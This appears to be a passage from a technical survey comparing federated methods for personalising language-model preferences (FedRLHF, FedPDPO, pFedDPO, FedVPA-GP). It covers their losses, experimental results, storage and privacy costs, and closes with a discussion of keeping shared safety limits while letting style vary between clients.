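The safest way to use a client's reward model might be to have it pick from a few answers written by an unchanged language model. This would also avoid training a separate language model for each phone user. But it can only help if at least one answer is the kind the user wants, and the five-country survey suggests that a model's usual answers to a prompt are often very similar.

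## FedPDPO, pFedDPO and FedVPA-GP: a different model for each client

A personal reward model can only score answers, so a client that wants different answers also needs a language model that generates them. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the simplest design, in which each client runs its own reinforcement learning on a copy of the shared model. Three methods from 2026 go further by keeping part of the model, or a summary of the client's preferences, separate for each client.

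### FedRLHF: a feedback loop at each client

In each round of FedRLHF, a client takes the server's model, collects its own user's feedback on what the model produces, and improves the model to earn more of this reward:

$$R_k = R_k^0 + \lambda H_k$$

Here $R_k^0$ is a general measure of quality (such as fluency), $H_k$ is client $k$'s feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. The server then averages the clients' changes, as in FedAvg. Every parameter is shared, so the next round overwrites each client's version. A client has a personal model only if it keeps the copy it trained last.

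Fan and colleagues measure personalisation by $P_k$, the average KL divergence between client $k$'s policy $\pi_k$ and the shared one. They prove that the general reward the shared policy earns, averaged over $K$ clients, satisfies

$$J_g \ge \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} J_k^0(\pi_k) - \frac{C}{K}\sum_{k}\sqrt{P_k}$$

where $J_k^0(\pi_k)$ is the general reward that client $k$'s own policy earns and $C$ is a constant. They also write that, as $\lambda$ grows, personalisation increases in proportion to $\lambda^2$ and global performance falls in proportion to $\lambda$. Their proof shows less than this, because it only gives upper limits. Doubling $\lambda$ could quadruple the divergence and double the loss in performance, but it needn't do either.

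In one experiment, the clients were ten users of the film site MovieLens, and a small network (not a language model) learned to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. Global accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% in five rounds, but some users benefited far more than others. The rank correlation between the predictions and a user's own ratings ended at 0.61 for one user and 0.06 for another, where 0 means no relation. With 50 users, accuracies spread further apart as training went on. (Some of the accuracy figures must be wrong, since Fan and colleagues describe global accuracy as an average over clients but give the best client only 75.3%.)

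In the other experiment, five clients, simulating review sites, trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Their weights on positive sentiment ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, with the rest on fluency. The client with a sentiment weight of 0.9 gained most in sentiment, but its fluency score fell noticeably. The client with a weight of 0.1 kept its fluency while its sentiment score fluctuated. All five rewarded both qualities and differed only in the balance, so the conflict between them was mild. The experiment also used only one mix of clients, so it can't show how a client's results change as the others become less like it.

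### FedPDPO: a shared adapter and private heads

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps some parts of each client's model private throughout training. Every client has the same frozen language model and trains four parts on top of it. The sizes are for DistilGPT-2, the small model used in most of the experiments.

| Part | What it does | Goes to the server? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
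| LoRA adapter | Adjusts the frozen model's internal vectors | Yes | 0.3 million |
| Bottleneck adapter | Compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 256, expands it again and adds it to the original | No | 0.4 million |
| Language head | Turns the vectors into token probabilities | No | 38 million |
| Reward head | Turns an answer's average vector into one score | No | 0.2 million |

In each round, a client first trains its private components with the LoRA adapter fixed. It then trains the adapter with the private components fixed, and uploads the adapter for averaging.

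The reward head is meant to fix a weakness of DPO, whose reward is implicit in the language model's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that this implicit reward predicts preferences poorly on data unlike the training data. They therefore add a second, explicit margin:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{ir}} + w\,s\,\Delta_{\text{er}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

The implicit margin $\Delta_{\text{ir}}$ is DPO's $\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$, and $\Delta_{\text{er}}$ is the reward head's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The factor $s$ is the average size of the implicit margins in a batch divided by that of the explicit ones, which puts the two on the same scale. The weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training.

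For example, if the implicit margins average 2 in size and the explicit ones 0.5, $s$ is 4. A pair with an implicit margin of −1 and an explicit margin of 0.5 then has a total margin of 0 when $w$ is 0.5, which rises to 2 when $w$ is 1.5. By the end of training, the loss treats this pair as correctly ranked although the language model still favours the wrong answer. That's a concern because the reward head isn't used to write answers or in the test, which scores a pair as correct if the language model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. The reward head can therefore help only by changing what the other parts learn. The paper's two theorems don't settle whether it should help, since they show only that a corrected Bradley–Terry margin is still a Bradley–Terry margin.

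Zhu and colleagues ran three kinds of test. In the first, the preferred answer continued a film review positively, and clients held pairs of different difficulty. In the second, the preferred answer was the more secure of two programs, and clients held different programming languages. In the third, the three clients held web-based question answering, Python code and general instructions. The baselines were FedDPO and four older methods for personalised federated learning, each with DPO and with PPO. The DPO versions did better. The table gives their accuracy (%), averaged over five runs.

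| Test | Clients | FedDPO | Best other baseline | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| Film reviews | 10 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Secure code | 3 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Secure code | 11 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Three fields | 3 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Three fields, TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 | 72.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

FedPDPO did best in every comparison, and its lead grew with the number of clients. With ten review clients instead of three, each has less data and a narrower range of difficulty, which lowered FedDPO's accuracy by six points and FedPDPO's by two. With ten review clients, removing the bottleneck adapter lowered FedPDPO's accuracy from 85.2% to 82.4%, and removing the reward head instead lowered it to 81.9%. Without the reward head, FedPDPO still kept over 60% of its gain over FedDPO, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the new loss.

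Zhu and colleagues write that their results show an advantage over isolated training, but they didn't test a client training alone. That comparison would matter most to a client. About 99% of the parameters that a client trains never leave it, so clients might do almost as well without a server. FedPDPO's clients also make an extra pass over their data each round to train the private parts, which may explain some of its lead.

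The clients in these tests would also agree about which answer is better, since they all prefer positive reviews or secure code. Private heads could give two clients opposite answers to the same question, but these experiments test only domain differences.

### pFedDPO: a shared base and a private adapter

In pFedDPO, Jiang and Sarkar reverse this division. The adapter stays private, and clients train and upload the base model, which FedPDPO freezes. If $\theta$ stands for the base model's parameters and $\phi_i$ for client $i$'s adapter, the objective is to minimise

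$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\phi_i}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta,\phi_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is client $i$'s DPO loss. In other words, the best base model is the one that gives clients the lowest average loss after each has fitted its own adapter. In each round, a client loads the new base, puts its stored adapter back, trains both together for a few steps and uploads only the change in the base.

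In the earlier example of two groups with losses $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$, FedDPO settled at $x=0$, where both groups have a loss of 0.5. If each client can add a private shift $\phi_i$ to $x$, it can bring its own loss to zero whatever $x$ is. This removes the conflict, but it also removes any reason to share $x$. Real adapters are too small to absorb all the differences between clients, so the base model still has something to learn.

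The theorem keeps the form of Jiang's bound for FedDPO but changes the term for differences between clients:

$$16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa^2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2 + C\varepsilon_\phi$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients for the base still differ once each client has its best adapter, and $\varepsilon_\phi$ measures how far the actual adapters are from the best ones. The bound improves if the adapters remove more disagreement than their incomplete training adds. Jiang and Sarkar show that $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is no larger than $\kappa^2$ only approximately, and only if the clients' adapters change the model along similar directions. Two clients with opposite tastes in tone might meet this condition, since they could move the model opposite ways along the same line, but clients who care about unrelated things might not.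 The proof also relies on the part of the FedDPO analysis that has the gap.

The experiments used the same model and the same numbers of clients, preference pairs and rounds as Jiang's tests of FedDPO. These are the approximate final results:

| Data | Measure | FedDPO | pFedDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit answers) | Gradient norm | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | Accuracy (%) | 82 | 80 |
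| HH-RLHF | Gradient norm | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Accuracy (%) | 92 | 95 |

The lower gradient norm, which users wouldn't notice, means that the base model has nearly stopped changing. This is partly a result of the design, since the adapter does some of the learning that the base would otherwise do. Users would notice whether the model favours the answers they prefer, and on that measure pFedDPO was slightly behind on one dataset and slightly ahead on HH-RLHF. The lead on HH-RLHF is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives pFedDPO's average accuracy there as 90–92%.

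These accuracies come from the clients' training pairs, so they don't show how well the models would predict new choices. The SHP results also seem inconsistent. A wrongly ranked pair has a DPO loss of at least 0.69, so 80% accuracy implies an average loss of at least 0.14, but the reported loss is 0.06. Perhaps the loss and the accuracy come from different batches. Jiang and Sarkar divided the pairs at random, so the clients had no distinct preferences for private adapters to learn. A fairer test would use clients with opposite tastes and measure accuracy on new pairs.

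### FedVPA-GP: 32 numbers for each client

Koo and colleagues share almost the whole model across clients and summarise each client's preferences in a list of 32 numbers, called $z$. This list is a latent variable, which means the system can't observe it directly and has to infer it from the client's choices.

Clients first train a selector that picks answer A or B, as in FedBis, and an encoder that produces $z$. The encoder subtracts the model's internal vector for the rejected answer from the one for the chosen answer, then outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which reflects the estimate's uncertainty, for each of the 32 numbers in $z$. The rest also follows FedBis, except that the selector uses a given client's $z$ when it labels the server's new answers, and the language model takes $z$ as an extra input during DPO. One language model can therefore write differently for different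 clients.

The encoder and selector train on a loss with two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\text{choices}\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's estimate for the client, and $p$ is the prior, the distribution assumed for $z$ before seeing any of the client's choices. (This $\beta$ is separate from the one in DPO.) In ordinary variational preference learning, the prior for each number in $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the penalty for moving away from it is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1)$. This penalty is 0 at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and 2.3 at $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$.

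Suppose $\beta$ is 1, an informative $z$ improves the log-probability of each choice by 0.1, and the penalty for moving away from the prior is 2.3. For a client with 100 choices, the total log-probability improves by 10, so using $z$ lowers the loss. For a client with ten choices, it improves by only 1, so the loss is lower if the encoder ignores the choices and returns the prior. If this happens for every client, $z$ no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call posterior collapse.

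Koo and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.01, so this penalty is probably not the whole cause in their experiments. They also point out that $z$ gets little training signal if the base model already predicts A or B confidently. With Qwen-2, they therefore hid the base model's predictions half the time.

FedVPA-GP has two further defences against collapse. The first replaces the fixed prior with a weighted mixture of the estimates for clients from the previous round, $p(z)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$. Each client learns its own weights through a formula called Gumbel-Softmax:

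$$w_j = \frac{e^{(\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\log\pi_k+g_k)/\tau}}$$

The values $\pi_j$ are trainable, $g_j$ is random noise that varies which peers get the most weight during training, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a few peers. A client with ten choices can then move its estimate close to that of a similar client with little penalty.

The second defence uses two prototypes, which are reference points for types of preference and start at right angles to each other. The server sorts clients into two equal-sized clusters by their average $z$. An extra loss then pulls each client's $z$ towards its cluster's prototype and keeps the prototypes at right angles. This loss helps to produce the clear separation between clients in the paper's plots, so the separation alone is weak evidence that $z$ captures preferences.

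### Win rates with 10, 50 and 100 clients

The main experiment divided HH-RLHF between equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness clients. The table gives win rates (%) against an untrained baseline, for helpfulness and then harmlessness. FedVPL uses the latent variable without the mixture prior or the prototypes.

| Model | Clients | FedDPO | FedVPL | FedVPA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 10 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 62.2 / 84.6 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
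| Qwen-2 0.5B | 50 | 43.1 / 69.2 | 54.2 / 78.1 | 58.3 / 84.1 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 100 | 41.5 / 67.2 | 53.1 / 77.3 | 55.2 / 82.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 10 | 52.3 / 83.1 | 66.8 / 89.2 | 73.2 / 96.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 50 | 44.2 / 78.5 | 56.4 / 84.3 | 64.5 / 95.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 100 | 41.2 / 75.3 | 53.3 / 80.4 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

FedVPA-GP had the highest win rate in every row. All methods got worse with more clients, because each client had less data. Between 10 and 100 clients, FedVPA-GP's win rate on helpfulness fell more than FedDPO's (11 points against 7 with Qwen-2), but it stayed well ahead.

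It's less clear that preference types explain FedVPA-GP's lead. Koo and colleagues show that $z$ collapses in FedVPL, so it should carry almost no information about the client. Yet with Qwen-2 and ten clients, FedVPL achieved about three-quarters of FedVPA-GP's improvement over FedDPO on helpfulness. The test with unequal groups is puzzling too. If eight of ten clients have helpfulness data, sorting the ten into equal clusters must give some of those eight the other group's prototype, but the win rates of 68.3% and 87.2% were about as good as with equal groups.

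The selector's published formula raises a more basic doubt:

$$\text{scores}(A,B\mid z) = \text{base scores}(A,B) + f(z)$$

The function $f$ depends only on $z$, so a given $z$ adds the same amount to the score for the letter A (the first answer) whatever the two answers are. Suppose the base scores favour a refusal by 1 point in either position, and a client's $z$ adds 3 points to A. The selector will then pick whichever answer comes first, rather than consistently preferring the less cautious one. To reverse a preference, $z$ would have to interact with the content of the answers. The code may include such an interaction, but the paper's equations and pseudocode don't.

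The evaluation settings allow up to 30 test samples at a time. If that limit applied to the main results, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The only judging prompt in the paper is for choosing the "more helpful and harmless" response, so it doesn't test whether a client's answers match that client's own priority.

### New clients and clients with few choices

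None of these methods can give a personal model to a new client with no data. Even the shared part may work badly alone, since FedPDPO's adapter was trained with other clients' private heads, and pFedDPO's base was trained with their adapters. Kim and colleagues and *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) found that local fine-tuning of a shared reward model works well when it starts from an averaged model, but this also requires data from the client.

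In FedVPA-GP, a new client can run the encoder on its choices and get its $z$ without any training. Koo and colleagues tested this with ten clients left out of training. FedVPA-GP's win rates were 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, two or three points lower than for clients that took part in training. FedVPL's win rates fell by seven to nine points. The result is promising for new clients that have some data, although it doesn't resolve the doubt about what $z$ represents.

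Joint training helps when each client has little preference data. Yang and colleagues gave each of 15 clients 20 examples from UltraFeedback and trained adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of models offers better trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Training alone from a random start gave a hypervolume of 0.728, and starting from jointly trained parameters gave 0.820. A new client would start from the parameters of the cluster that suits it and adapt them with a few examples. Dong and colleagues, who worked with data collected in one place, found smaller benefits. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, and methods that also learned from other people improved on it by at most 6%.

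With only 20 choices to learn from, a personal model can easily learn a preference the user doesn't have. If 1,000 users don't care about length and choose at random between a longer and a shorter answer 20 times, about 115 of them will pick the longer one, or the shorter one, at least 14 times. The model could also find false patterns in tone, formality or the use of lists. Keeping the personal model close to the shared one, for example with the KL penalty or the mixture prior, reduces this risk but also makes real, unusual preferences slower to learn.

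### Storing and serving the variants

The storage needed to keep a variant for every client depends on what is private. For a million phone users, at two bytes per number, FedPDPO's private parts would take up about 77 TB with DistilGPT-2. pFedDPO's private adapters would need about 0.3 TB, and FedVPA-GP's 32 numbers per user would need 64 MB. FedPDPO's private parts grow with the model, to about 103 million parameters per client with TinyLlama.

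If everything runs on the phones, each phone stores only its own parts. But pFedDPO's clients then have to train and upload the whole base model, about 14 GB per round for a 7-billion-parameter model. FedVPA-GP adds only 256 bytes to a client's upload and makes a round about 18% longer than in FedDPO. If the language model is too large for a phone, the company has to run it, and users must then send their adapter or $z$ to the server, so private adapters would no longer be private.

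Even during training, FedVPA-GP shares each client's preference summary, a mean and variance. The server sends these summaries to the clients in the next round, which use them as a mixture prior. If there are two well-separated preference types, the summaries could reveal which type another client belongs to. Ordinary secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the prior uses the individual summaries.

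### Should refusals vary between clients?

Personalisation is easiest to justify for matters of taste. If one phone user wants jokes and another doesn't, giving each what they want harms nobody. But some standards, such as refusing to help build a bomb, protect people other than the user, so a client who keeps choosing dangerous answers shouldn't get a model that writes them.

Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge the risk that a private adapter, which the server can't inspect, could encode harmful preferences that averaging would have moderated. They suggest monitoring or auditing the adapters, but this would weaken the privacy the method is meant to provide. Koo and colleagues also call for safety guardrails and write that modelling harmlessness explicitly reduces the risk. But their method treats harmlessness as one of two preference types, so in principle a client with only helpfulness data can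 get a less harmless model.

Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They compared eight ways of personalising preference models, mostly reward models, and found declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. Koo and colleagues' results look more reassuring, since average harmlessness rose along with helpfulness. However, their paper doesn't report how the models for helpfulness clients, which are the most likely to become less safe, responded to dangerous requests.

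One reply is to fix the limits for everyone and let only style vary. For example, the company could train each client's policy $\pi_k$ to maximise the client's own reward under a shared limit on harm:

$$\max_{\pi_k}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(x,y)\big]\le c$$

The harm score $h$ and the limit $c$ are the same for all clients. If safety were just another weighted term in the reward, a client's strong preferences could outweigh it. Similarly, in FedRLHF, the client that put the most weight on sentiment lost fluency. A limit on average harm still allows an occasional very harmful answer, so a separate check on each answer would be safer.

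The company could run such a check on its own server, but it would then see users' prompts and answers. A check on the phone would keep them private, but a determined user could remove it. Someone also has to decide which standards should be the same for everyone. A hospital pharmacist may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, while an app for teenagers should probably withhold it. The company could openly grant that exception to a verified hospital instead of letting a model infer it from a few hundred choices.

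This division between fixed limits and flexible style seems reasonable, but none of the four methods includes or tests it. A direct test would personalise a model only on helpfulness choices, send it harmful requests, and compare its refusals with and without the shared limit.
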